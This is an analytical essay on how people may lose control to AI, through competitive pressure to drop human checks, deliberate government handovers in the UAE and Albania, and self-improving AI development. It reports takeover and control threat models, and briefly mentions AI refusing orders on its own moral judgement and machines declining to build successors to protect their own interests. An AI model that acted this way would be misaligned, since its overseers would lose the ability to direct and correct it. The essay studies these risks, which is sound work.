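Some borrowers might pay extra for a person who listens to them. If this raised the profit of the only bank with human checks from 4 to 8, that bank would have no reason to drop its checks after its rival did. But if both banks had checks, either would still gain by dropping them, so the market would settle with one bank of each kind, and human judgement would survive there, perhaps as a luxury.

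The borrower might also get less than she paid for. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. They worry that such teams could win on efficiency while producing work that departs from human values. At a bank, such a team could be a friendly officer who reads out the program's answer.

A bank with no serious rivals can keep its officers without losing customers, but it has the same reason as any other bank to drop checks that cost more than they save. Hendrycks describes an optimistic scenario in which one trustworthy company dominates the AI market, though he considers it highly improbable. But market power among AI developers doesn't protect the firms that use AI from competition. A handful of developers may be easy to regulate, but thousands of their customers still decide separately when to stop checking.

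A rule that binds every rival works like the penalty in the game. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a rule costs, the more a firm gains by evading it, and a country that adopts the rule alone may fall behind. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, asks what oversight is worth when the overseers don't understand what is happening and know they may lose their jobs if they slow things down. The game leaves this problem out, because a bank in it either has checks or doesn't. A real bank could obey the rule by keeping its officers but give each of them a thousand files a day, too many to review properly.

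Expected losses from errors can lead firms to keep checks even without a regulator. If a bank expects to lose an extra 4 a year on bad loans without checks, it will keep the checks whatever its rival does. But this works less well when the losses come late. The imaginary program described earlier makes no errors for nineteen years and then misjudges ten thousand loans at once. A careless bank could use those nineteen years to undercut the careful ones, which might close before the losses came. The pressure to drop checks should therefore be strongest where many firms compete on price and the harm from mistakes comes late or falls on other people.

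### Rivalry between states

Two rival states have no regulator above them to impose the penalty. They can sign a treaty, but inspectors would find it harder to measure how long an officer spends on a decision than to count missiles. A state that falls behind also risks more than a bank does, since it could lose a war. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation to be at a disadvantage to those that give machines more power. Competition to hand over power is different from the race to build better AI, because a state could own the best models and still have its officers make the decisions.

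Faster targeting can leave less time for human review, even if nobody orders that review to end. Suppose ten analysts have a combined 4,800 working minutes each day. If a program proposes 100 targets, the analysts can spend 48 minutes on each. If it proposes 2,000 and their commander wants an answer on all of them, they have less than two and a half minutes for each. The analysts still have formal authority over every strike, but they no longer have time to find out anything the program doesn't tell them.

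Israeli intelligence officers described something like this to the magazine *+972* in April 2024. They had worked with Lavender, a program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The army replied that Lavender was only a database and that its analysts had to examine targets independently. The officers said their own superiors pressed them for more targets. They did not describe an enemy with a faster program, so an army can cut human review short even when no rival state is automating.

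Leaders have been more willing to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them. Restraint is less of a disadvantage here than in air defence or a bombing campaign. A country that can hide missiles in submarines can still retaliate after an attack, so it gains little from responding a few minutes sooner, and a single error could destroy it. But the two leaders set up no inspections, and a president who makes the decision personally may still depend on a machine to detect whether an attack is under way.

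*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may shrink in steps too subtle to detect before people have ceded authority, and suggests tracking that control over time. An army could, for instance, record how long each human review takes and how often it changes the decision.

### How the defences weaken each other

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people who lose influence in the economy could rely on the state for long to get it back. A government could tax AI companies and share out the money, but it would depend less on its citizens while they depended more on it. They compare this with states that are funded by oil revenue and can ignore their people. Citizens might instead ask the government to protect them from manipulative machine-made culture, but that would give it power over what they read and watch. Making the government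 more democratic would expose it further to any effects that culture had on voters' opinions. The companies that profit from automation could also spend the proceeds on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

One of the authors, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, took the political argument further in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025. He argues that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because they needed them. He thinks voters will keep electing politicians who promise human oversight but fail to deliver it because competition constrains them. Wiblin objected that people without jobs would have more time to make trouble, and AI to help them do it. Duvenaud agreed, and expects governments to restrict protest for that reason.

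Rich countries already offer some evidence against this. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that nearly all of them make large transfers to people whose labour the market values little, especially the elderly. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that can do all human work.) Mowshowitz thinks the case for gradual disempowerment is even stronger than Kulveit and colleagues make it, but he considers the link between taxation and representation less important than they do. Norway has drawn part of its income from oil for half a century and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil. Every state that supports its pensioners also still needs most of its other citizens to work. These examples therefore show that states don't always neglect people who depend on them, but not what a government would do if it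 needed none of its citizens.

In *Gradual Empowerment?*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) expects checks and balances to last. He argues that an individual has almost no bargaining power against a united society, but that this rarely harms anyone because societies seldom unite against one person. He sees no reason to expect AI systems to unite either, least of all Chinese systems with American ones. Mowshowitz replies that the argument does not depend on machines colluding. The example of the two banks supports his reply, since they lose their checks by failing to act together and could have kept them by making an agreement.

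### Whether owners would keep control

People could lose influence and still live well. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 10,000 while people's share of it falls from 100 per cent to 5 per cent. Their income rises from 100 to 500, but they no longer direct 95 per cent of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. If machines in the same economy bid up the price of land and energy tenfold, people with five times the income could buy only half as much of either as before.

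Duvenaud thinks people could live comfortably for a long time before a shortage of some basic resource puts them in danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of regaining their influence.

Ownership might prevent even relative disempowerment. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if machines earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people and could have AI invest it for them. If machines did earn wages, competition among easily copied workers might keep wages close to the cost of running the machines, and governments could tax the rest. The paper also argues that there is no competitive reason for machines to own anything, because an investor can let an AI make money for him without supervision and keep the profits.

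This would protect people with capital, and many have almost none. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42 per cent held no stocks in 2022. They expect that if machines could fully replace labour, nearly everything would end up with the people who are richest when that happens, or with their heirs, unless governments tax capital heavily. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts this and treats it as a different danger, in which a few people hold power over the rest, though the difference may not matter much to most of the population.

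Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that even the owners would stay in control. He compares them to the landed aristocrats, who held most of the capital and ran the government before the Industrial Revolution but lost their dominance over the next century or two. Factories and railways became more valuable than farmland. The aristocrats could not buy a share of everything, because much of the growth came from new firms that outsiders could not invest in. They also could not charge a factory owner everything the site was worth to him, because he knew more about factories than they did.

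Small losses of this kind add up when an economy grows fast. Millidge reasons that if the original owners capture 99 per cent of the new wealth in each round of growth, and the newcomers' wealth grows alongside theirs, the original owners' share of total wealth shrinks geometrically. At a loss of 1 per cent a round, it halves in 69 rounds. He thinks existing owners today probably capture less than half of new value. If their share halved every round, they would have less than 1 per cent after seven rounds.

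Yet the wealth that the aristocrats lost went to other people. For humanity to lose its share in the same way, machines would have to keep some of what they earn, either because the law lets them own property or because their owners no longer know where the money goes. A commenter on Millidge's essay adds that the aristocracy was never a single class with one interest. The same is true of humanity, and an owner who profits from letting his AI act freely has little reason to restrain it to protect humanity's share.

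Millidge's last reason applies even if machines never own anything. The gap between shareholders' formal and real authority would widen, because they would know even less than they do now about a company run by fast-moving AI systems in an industry nobody had heard of a year earlier. Christiano imagined investors whose advisers manipulate them into believing that their money has changed the world. Ownership could therefore preserve people's income for a long time but leave them with little say over the economy.

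How much say citizens kept would depend on what they owned. Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals for sharing out AI wealth by how much control each gives citizens. With a universal basic income, citizens receive money and can influence companies only through the governments they elect. With a state investment fund, the state also votes as a shareholder on their behalf. If citizens hold the shares themselves, they can vote directly. The proposal that gives the most control is for each citizen to own actual machines and a switch to turn them off, so that citizens could withhold their machines as workers now withhold their labour in a strike. Only this proposal would let an owner stop a machine without first persuading a manager or a minister, but Trammell and Ho admit that the switches may sound cartoonish and would carry immense risks.

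### Whether consent under pressure is voluntary

The two banks dropped their checks under pressure, though either could have refused. Each would have earned more if both had kept them, so their behaviour shows only how they respond to each other, not whether they want machines to decide. To find that out, someone would have to ask their directors to vote on a penalty of 4 that would bind both banks. Directors who would vote for it consented to dropping their own checks but not to the result, while those who would vote against it can't blame their rivals for the result.

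The political scientist Allan Dafoe made a similar distinction in a 2015 article on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. As Kulveit and colleagues summarise him, everyone may be free for a time to make uncompetitive choices, but economic and military competition still constrains the outcome on a large scale. How far competition excuses a firm or state depends on whether it could have reached a binding agreement with its rivals. Hostile states that cannot inspect each other's command posts have a fairly good excuse, while banks that could petition a shared regulator have a poor one. Companies that build AI have an incentive to oppose some regulation that would bind them and their rivals alike, and a company that lobbies against such a rule cannot then claim that competition left it no choice.

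## Handing over authority on purpose

People may also hand over authority because they want to, without pressure from rivals and knowing how much they are giving up. Some people argue for doing this, at least in certain fields, and two governments have announced plans that look like it, though Kaczynski ruled out such a voluntary transfer.

### Reasons to choose a handover

The argument that machines should be in charge because they make better decisions is strongest where everyone wants the same result. A patient wants to survive her operation and may not care who performs it. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* attacks the AI companies but gives a fair version of this argument. If robot surgeons were better in every respect, it could become unethical to let humans operate when a robot was available. The same could happen in one field after another, until leaving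 people in charge seemed as reckless as letting an eight-year-old dock a cruise ship.

When machines would do a life-critical job more safely than people, delaying the handover means more deaths. Suppose that 10,000 people a year die on a country's roads and that self-driving cars would cause a tenth as many deaths. Each year that people keep driving, 9,000 people die who would otherwise have lived. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told *The New York Times* in February 2026 that people would want to leave "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*.

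A second reason to hand over authority is to reduce corruption. An official who awards road contracts may favor a relative's company or take a bribe, which a program has no motive to do. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, α is below 1 for the official, and Athey and colleagues set it at 1 for the machine. A country with a corrupt civil service might therefore gain more from a mediocre program than a well-run country would from a good one. But somebody still writes the program, chooses its data and sets the conditions of the tender, and a builder can bribe that person instead.

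Advocates can also point out that governments already hand over decisions they don't trust themselves to make. In 1997 the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates, partly because ministers had been tempted to cut them before elections. But the government still chooses the inflation target and can legally give the Bank orders in an emergency, and Parliament can repeal the arrangement. This is a precedent for letting someone else decide how to reach a goal while elected politicians still choose the goal and can take the decision back.

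### Competence and the right to rule

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund answers anyone who claims power because they know more: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietician may know better than her neighbour what he should eat, but this doesn't entitle her to lock his fridge. Nor would a machine be entitled to run a country just because it would do so better than parliament.

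The objection rules out imposing a machine on people. It has less force if they choose the machine themselves, since a patient who hires the dietician has given her some authority. A majority might vote for government by machine in a fair referendum, but those who voted against it would not have chosen it. Losers accept an election partly because they can win the next one, and they would lose that chance if the country could not reverse the handover.

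Some people value deciding for themselves even when they decide worse. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person cannot freely sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to end it. An advocate of the handover can reply that people restrict their future choices all the time, by marrying or signing a mortgage, and that the satisfaction of being in charge hardly justifies thousands of deaths. So anyone who defends self-determination has to say how much harm they would accept for it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has given a rough answer. In an October interview described in The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*, he said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's agency. He excluded "really catastrophic risk" but mentioned hacks and scams, though people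 ruined by scams might accept less harm than he would.

One objection to handing authority to machines is that people not yet born cannot consent to it. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and he proposed that every law should lapse after nineteen years. However, each generation binds the next through its debts, borders and constitution, and a generation that refused a handover would also bind its children, perhaps to diseases that machines could have cured. But later citizens can amend a constitution they dislike. The objection is therefore strong against a permanent handover and weak against a limited one, such as a ten-year mandate that ends unless parliament renews it.

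Pope Leo XIV is more concerned with who is responsible for a decision. *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (Catholic World News, October 2026) reports that he told AI scientists on 30 October that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. He also warned that giving machines rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. Amodei singles out decisions about life too, but because machines could save the most lives there. Both men could be satisfied if a machine made the decision and a person was responsible for it, but a hospital would have to decide whether that person may overrule the machine. As the diagnosis example showed, a doctor who may overrule it can cause more deaths than she prevents.

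### Machines as heirs

A few writers would accept a permanent handover because they regard machines as humanity's descendants. The roboticist Hans Moravec called them our "mind children" in his 1988 book of that name. He expected people to benefit from the machines' work for a while and then fade away, like aged parents whose children have gone to seek their fortunes. In *Robot* (1999), he wrote that we should give the machines every advantage and bow out once we can no longer contribute.

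Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, and again in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that succession to machines is inevitable. He gave Patel four premises: humanity has no single government or common view of how the world should be run, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. In his view, people can choose whether to treat the machines as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to fear.

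Even if Sutton's premises are true, they support the prediction that succession will happen, but not the view that we should welcome it. And if it happens because nobody can coordinate to stop it, as his first premise implies, most people will have consented under pressure at best, even if a few feel proud.

Comparing machines to children assumes most of what has to be shown. Parents expect a child to feel joy and pain and to care about some of what they care about. Nothing in Sutton's four premises implies that the most capable machine would do either, and a universe full of clever machines that experienced nothing would be a poor thing to leave behind. Children also don't normally displace everyone else's children. A person could decide to make way for a machine herself, but she has no right to decide that for other people.

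Still, the view has some force against people who want humans to stay in charge simply because they are human. If machines did have richer lives and better judgement than people, keeping them as servants for ever would need a justification. Sutton asks for one, and the fact that humans came first is not a very persuasive answer.

### The Emirati plan

On 23 April 2026 the Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates announced that 50 per cent of "government sectors, services, and operations" would move to agentic AI within two years, according to the official account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. Agentic systems carry out a task in several steps without waiting for an instruction at each. The government also promised to redesign policies and procedures around what AI can do, to cut costs and speed up services. Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power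 half of government operations* quotes the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, as calling AI an "executive partner" that "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time".

The Cabinet later approved a first list of services to convert. According to the Dubai Media Office, the list has four categories: services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. These categories are so broad that they could cover anything from answering a question about opening hours to refusing a residence permit. In August officials opened another part of the project. *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) describes this part as covering strategy, foresight, policies and government performance, and policy work is much closer to governing than handling permits is.

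Officials have described the human role in two ways. At a progress review in May, they described AI for "autonomous execution and decision-making" (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*). At the August launch, the official Huda Al Hashimi used the slogan "Human leads, AI enables". Both could be true of different services, but they leave open what would count towards the 50 per cent. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at the company Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly that the government could reach its target if it included services where AI merely assists. Under that definition, a permit office where clerks approve an agent's drafts would count as much as one where the agent issues the permits. Roushdy thought that trust, governance and accountability still limited fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

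Mike Horseman, a partner at the consultancy Deloitte, says in Al Hammadi's *How Agentic AI could reshape government services in Abu Dhabi* that higher-risk decisions should stay under meaningful human oversight, and that governments will need clear rules on when an agent requires a person's approval. Deloitte was showing its own AI agents for the Abu Dhabi government at the time, so he had no incentive to exaggerate the difficulty.

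By the end of November, seven months into the two years, the government had a strategy, a training programme for 80,000 federal employees and a shared platform called FedAI on which ministries can build agents. Faisal reports in *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (2026) that 17 partners had joined it, including Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud. These steps are all preparation, and measuring how much authority has moved would require counting the decisions that took effect without an official's approval and those that an official reversed.

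The Emirati leaders chose this openly and set a numerical target, so it isn't drift, but it isn't a collective choice either. The Decoder's *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents* points to the lack of democratic checks and the limits on the press. About nine in ten residents are foreign nationals, who have no vote and whose right to stay depends on the kind of permit an agent might one day refuse. The rulers may give up very little. If agents replace clerks who had their own habits and loyalties, orders from the top may reach the public more exactly than before, and authority would move upwards as well as to machines. Wiener feared that rulers would use a governing machine this way more than he feared the machine would revolt.

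Ramos, a former senior official at UNESCO, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, call the plan reckless. They cite several governments whose algorithms wrongly cut benefits or accused people of fraud. They argue that an agent, like the lending program, can harm thousands of people with one mistake before anyone notices. When an agent decides in a chain of steps, nobody may be able to trace the error afterwards, and the citizen has to prove her innocence to a system that cannot explain the charge. They also object that the government will judge ministries by how quickly they adopt agents. I think this is their strongest point about incentives, because a minister who keeps human approval for difficult cases will look slow beside one who drops it. Drift can then occur within a deliberately chosen plan, through what they describe as a series of procurement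 decisions.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a virtual assistant, as the minister for public procurement and promised that it would make government tenders free of corruption. Diella had started that year on e-Albania, the website where citizens apply for official documents. In its new post it appeared as an animated figure in traditional dress and addressed parliament in a recorded speech while opposition members protested.

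Formal authority stayed with a human politician, because the president's decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Rama said decisions on tenders would pass to Diella step by step. Reuters, in *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption* (2025), noted that the government gave no details of human oversight and did not address the risk that someone might manipulate the program. Diella would have real authority only if ministries awarded contracts to the bidders it picked, including bidders they would rather have refused, and the title of minister does not ensure that they will.

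In October 2025 Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 assistants, one for each Socialist member of parliament. They would do clerical work, taking notes and telling members what they had missed. In December a court placed the director of AKSHI, the state agency that had developed Diella, under house arrest because anti-corruption prosecutors suspected her of rigging tenders. The arrest does not prove her guilt, and the suspicion did not concern Diella's choices. But the case shows why a program that takes no bribes cannot guarantee honest procurement, since people in an agency like AKSHI build it, maintain it and buy its parts.

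### Asking voters

Neither government asked its citizens first. IE University in Spain has asked people in other countries a similar question in its *European Tech Insights* polls. In 2019, a quarter of the Europeans polled favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country, and in the Netherlands 43 per cent did.

In the 2021 poll, 51 per cent of Europeans favoured reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to people's data. Support reached 66 per cent in Spain, 59 per cent in Italy and 56 per cent in Estonia, but 69 per cent of respondents in Britain, 56 per cent in the Netherlands and 54 per cent in Germany opposed the idea. Outside Europe, 75 per cent of Chinese respondents supported it and 60 per cent of Americans opposed it. Younger Europeans liked it more than those over 55 did.

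Enthusiasm for machine government probably did not double in two years. The two polls covered different sets of countries, and the later question combined two proposals, one of which is popular without any AI. Someone who thinks parliament has too many members could say yes mainly to get rid of some. The proposal also left most of the power with humans, because an AI with a few seats can be outvoted every time. The pollsters questioned only 2,769 people in eleven countries, or about 250 in each, so each country's result has a margin of error of about six percentage points. The results for Estonia and Germany are therefore hard to distinguish from an even split.

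Answering yes to such a poll question has no consequences, and very few voters have backed the idea on a ballot. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve" and promised to let an AI system shape his positions from what residents told it. He won 179 votes. In Cheyenne, Wyoming, a candidate for mayor who promised to let a chatbot make all his decisions won 327. Unknown independents usually do badly, so we can't infer from these results how an established party would do with the same offer. The polls are better evidence that people are unhappy with politicians than that they want software to govern them.

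### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies publicly argued about whether a deliberate handover would be right. Early in the month, Altman said that having to "lose all agency and control and voice in the future" in exchange for curing cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch". On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him at length. He wanted technology that gives all humans more agency, and thought this would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path".

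Three days later, the news site Axios reported that the view these executives were resisting was common inside Anthropic. According to Yeni Şafak's summary, some employees associated with Amodei had come to agree that humans will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. In a follow-up, reprinted as Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), Axios described the view more narrowly, as the belief that humanity should surrender some decision-making power once AI is capable enough. Axios also cited an old company slide about a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

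The evidence for such a large claim is thin. Axios relied on unnamed sources and did not establish how many employees hold the view. The slide is several years old. In Obsolete's wording, Anthropic's cofounder Jared Kaplan was asking what the company's vision of a better world was, with the utopia in brackets. The utopia could have been a proposal or a joke. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the idea was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", but added that people don't always think it's good. Ball works for a competitor, and his second remark matters more than his first because people can expect a handover without wanting one.

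Amodei answered the same day in a post, which NDTV Profit reprints. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. For millennia, he wrote, defenders of autocracy have claimed that it decides faster and better than democracy. Even if they were right, he would not trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, and he said this applied "word for word" to government by AI. He distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thought that automating such tasks would save many lives, but that society might want to slow automation where it destroys jobs too quickly, and that people would prefer to keep some activities for themselves.

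The distinction makes his February remark about life-critical cases consistent with his denial. It is harder to reconcile with a prediction from late 2024, also quoted in The Straits Times, that AI systems "will be the leaders" and will order humans around, although a prediction is not a recommendation. The distinction is also harder to apply to the many tasks that fall between driving a car and governing a country. Choosing who gets a loan is a task for one bank, but when machines do it for every bank, they determine who can start a business, which governments care about. Amodei wrote that no single decision-maker should choose what to automate, and that society, governments, companies and individual consumers would each decide some of it. This liberal answer leaves nobody in charge of the total, so even people who agree with his whole post could drift into a handover.

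Wang accused some rivals of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" while selling much the same products, and he has a point. Anthropic's Claude Code runs commands that a second model approves, and Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's own code in September. OpenAI sells a similar coding agent, Codex, which can work through a task unattended. Meta's advertising tools choose who sees an advertisement and how to spend the customer's budget. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* observes that Wang did not say whether Meta was on the default path. Altman went further than his rivals in one respect when he told *Forbes* in February that he ultimately wanted to hand the leadership of OpenAI to an AI, as Agarwal (2026) reports in *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI*. A machine leading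 a company as powerful as OpenAI would be hard to describe as merely doing a task.

The companies may differ more in what they let a model judge for itself. Anthropic wrote a constitution for Claude that sets out the values it should have. In remarks that appear in Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argues that this constitution could give Claude great authority over ethical questions, including whom to grant power. A model that refuses an order on moral grounds does take a decision away from the person who gave the order. Anthropic replies to such worries that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. And a model with no values of its own would serve whoever controlled it, which is the danger Wiener described.

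Obsolete raises a different objection, that the companies have already made the most important choice without asking anyone. It asks whether any country's public would vote to build machines meant to replace its labour. Amodei has said that some joint oversight by democratic governments may be the right direction but would take years to arrange, and he expects very powerful AI much sooner. If both his forecasts are right, voters will be consulted after the machines exist, when refusing them will be harder.

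The rivals nearly agree that people should not hand control to AI. Wang finds it hard to imagine people keeping control over AI that improves itself without constraint, or over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Amodei also says that limits on self-improvement may be necessary. In an interview described in TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, Altman warns that people might cede control "intentionally or accidentally" and be unable to get it back. Each of the three runs or helps to run a company building the systems that he thinks could bring about a handover.

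## Whether self-improving machines depend on human choices

Wang and Amodei both single out recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. If machines could do this alone, a handover might not need anyone's consent. Machines may need human labour, meaning people's ideas, code and experiments. They may also need human permission, meaning that people supply the money, chips and electricity, set the goals and decide who may use the result. The common reply that people drive the whole process and can stop it does not distinguish between these two kinds of dependence. A company could no longer work on its machines and still be able to stop them, just as a landowner whose tenants do all the farming still decides whether they may stay.

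### What Good's argument leaves out

The classic argument that machines will outgrow human help comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing breaking German codes. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

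This argument shows that human designers would become unnecessary, but it leaves open who would build what the machine designed, and why. For example, a better chip exists only as a design until somebody with a factory decides to make it.

The philosopher David Chalmers allowed for that decision in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He argued that there will be human-level AI, which will lead to AI more intelligent than any person, and then to AI as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. But he made every step conditional on the absence of "defeaters", which include disasters, disinclination and active prevention. People might not want to build the next system, or might stop others from building it. The machines might also be disinclined to build it, either because people designed them that way or because they saw that a successor would threaten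 their own interests.

A believer in the intelligence explosion can answer that one machine eager to build successors would be enough. Chalmers accepts this if that machine comes first, but more reluctant machines built earlier might stop it. Human reluctance is less secure because it can stop the process only while machines need something that people can withhold.

### Who decides at each step

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's work on Claude has changed since 2021. In 2026, Anthropic developed one generation of a model roughly as follows.

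| Step | Who does most of the work | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what the model should be good at | Researchers and executives | Executives and the board |
| Raising money | Executives and bankers | Investors and customers |
| Getting chips, buildings and power | Suppliers | Suppliers and governments |
| Writing code | Claude | Engineers and their managers |
| Running experiments | Increasingly Claude, on questions people choose | Research managers |
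| Training the model | Computers, with people and Claude fixing faults | Whoever controls the computers |
| Using the model to build the next one | Claude and researchers | Executives |
| Releasing it to customers | Staff | Executives and, in some places, regulators |

Machines have taken over much of the work in the middle of the table, but people still hold every place in the last column. Their control over money and chips is especially strong. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases in November, nearly all of it for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, while the company's revenue in the nine months before that year was $33.2 billion. Unless sales grow very fast, Anthropic will need outside funding to pay.

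The same contracts make permission harder to withdraw. A company that owes $70.7 billion for computers loses a great deal of money by leaving them idle, so its directors are less free to slow down than they were before signing.

Using a new model to build the next one is the step that matters most for self-improvement and the one outsiders see least. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the recent acceleration at Anthropic came from models the company had not released, which finished training between July and October 2026. A regulator who controlled only what companies sell to the public would have had no authority over those models.

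### The tenfold limit

Suppose that developing a new model takes 100 weeks of work, done one task after another, and that people must do 10 weeks of it themselves, no faster than before. If machines do the other 90 weeks of work nine times as fast, that work takes 10 weeks and the model is ready in 20, a fivefold speed-up. Even if machines did their part instantly, the model would still take 10 weeks, so development can speed up at most tenfold.

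In general, if people do a share h of the work and machines do the rest k times as fast, the process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k),

which can never be more than 1/h. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The ceiling rises quickly as the human share approaches zero, from 10 when people do a tenth of the work to 20 at a twentieth and 100 at a hundredth. A company that automates everything except the last 5 per cent has removed less of the limit than one might think, and automating most of that remainder would matter more than anything it did before.

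The calculation assumes that nobody can skip the human work, speed it up or do it while the machines are busy. It also leaves out time spent waiting. A training run that takes eight weeks on a given set of chips takes that long whether a person or a machine wrote the code. More chips would shorten the run, but someone has to agree to buy them.

The share of work people do is also hard to infer from how much they produce. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, reasons that if every piece of code also requires a fixed amount of other work, faster coding can raise output only so far. An engineer who spent half her time on required meetings and planning could at most have doubled her output by coding faster. An eightfold rise means that the other work went faster too, or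 that engineers now produce code they would once have thought not worth writing. Anthropic reports some code of the second kind. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors, a job that the engineer supervising it thought would have taken a person four years. Kwa adds that colleagues at METR disagree with his modelling.

### How much work people still do

The share of Anthropic's code written by Claude rose from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025 to more than 80 per cent by May 2026 and over 90 per cent by September. Anthropic wrote in its share-sale filing, quoted by The Straits Times, that each new version of Claude "directly accelerates development of the next".

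People may still do far more than a tenth of the work. If coding used to take 40 per cent of everyone's time, and Claude now does nine-tenths of it, people still have 64 per cent of the old work to do, so the whole job can go at most about 1.6 times as fast. The important question is how far machines have got with the non-coding work, which is mostly deciding what to try and judging the results.

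Anthropic tested models' research judgement on 129 real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64 per cent. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, these scores don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The rise in the score is better evidence that the models improved, although the judge was also Claude.

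In another experiment, agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

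One objection is that choosing which problem to work on matters most. Anthropic answers that breakthroughs arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. This explains why progress can speed up a great deal even if machines lack research taste, but it doesn't show that the human share of the work could reach zero. Anthropic also suspects that machines will eventually acquire research taste, as they have other skills they once lacked, but admits that it is unclear whether today's methods can produce it.

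The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on internal data and about fifteen staff interviews. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be 1.3 or 3 times. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, mainly AI that assists researchers. Fully autonomous contributions played a smaller part, though there are signs that they will soon play a larger one. One finding, as Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish summarised it in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), is that AI cannot yet make the most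 important contributions to training on its own.

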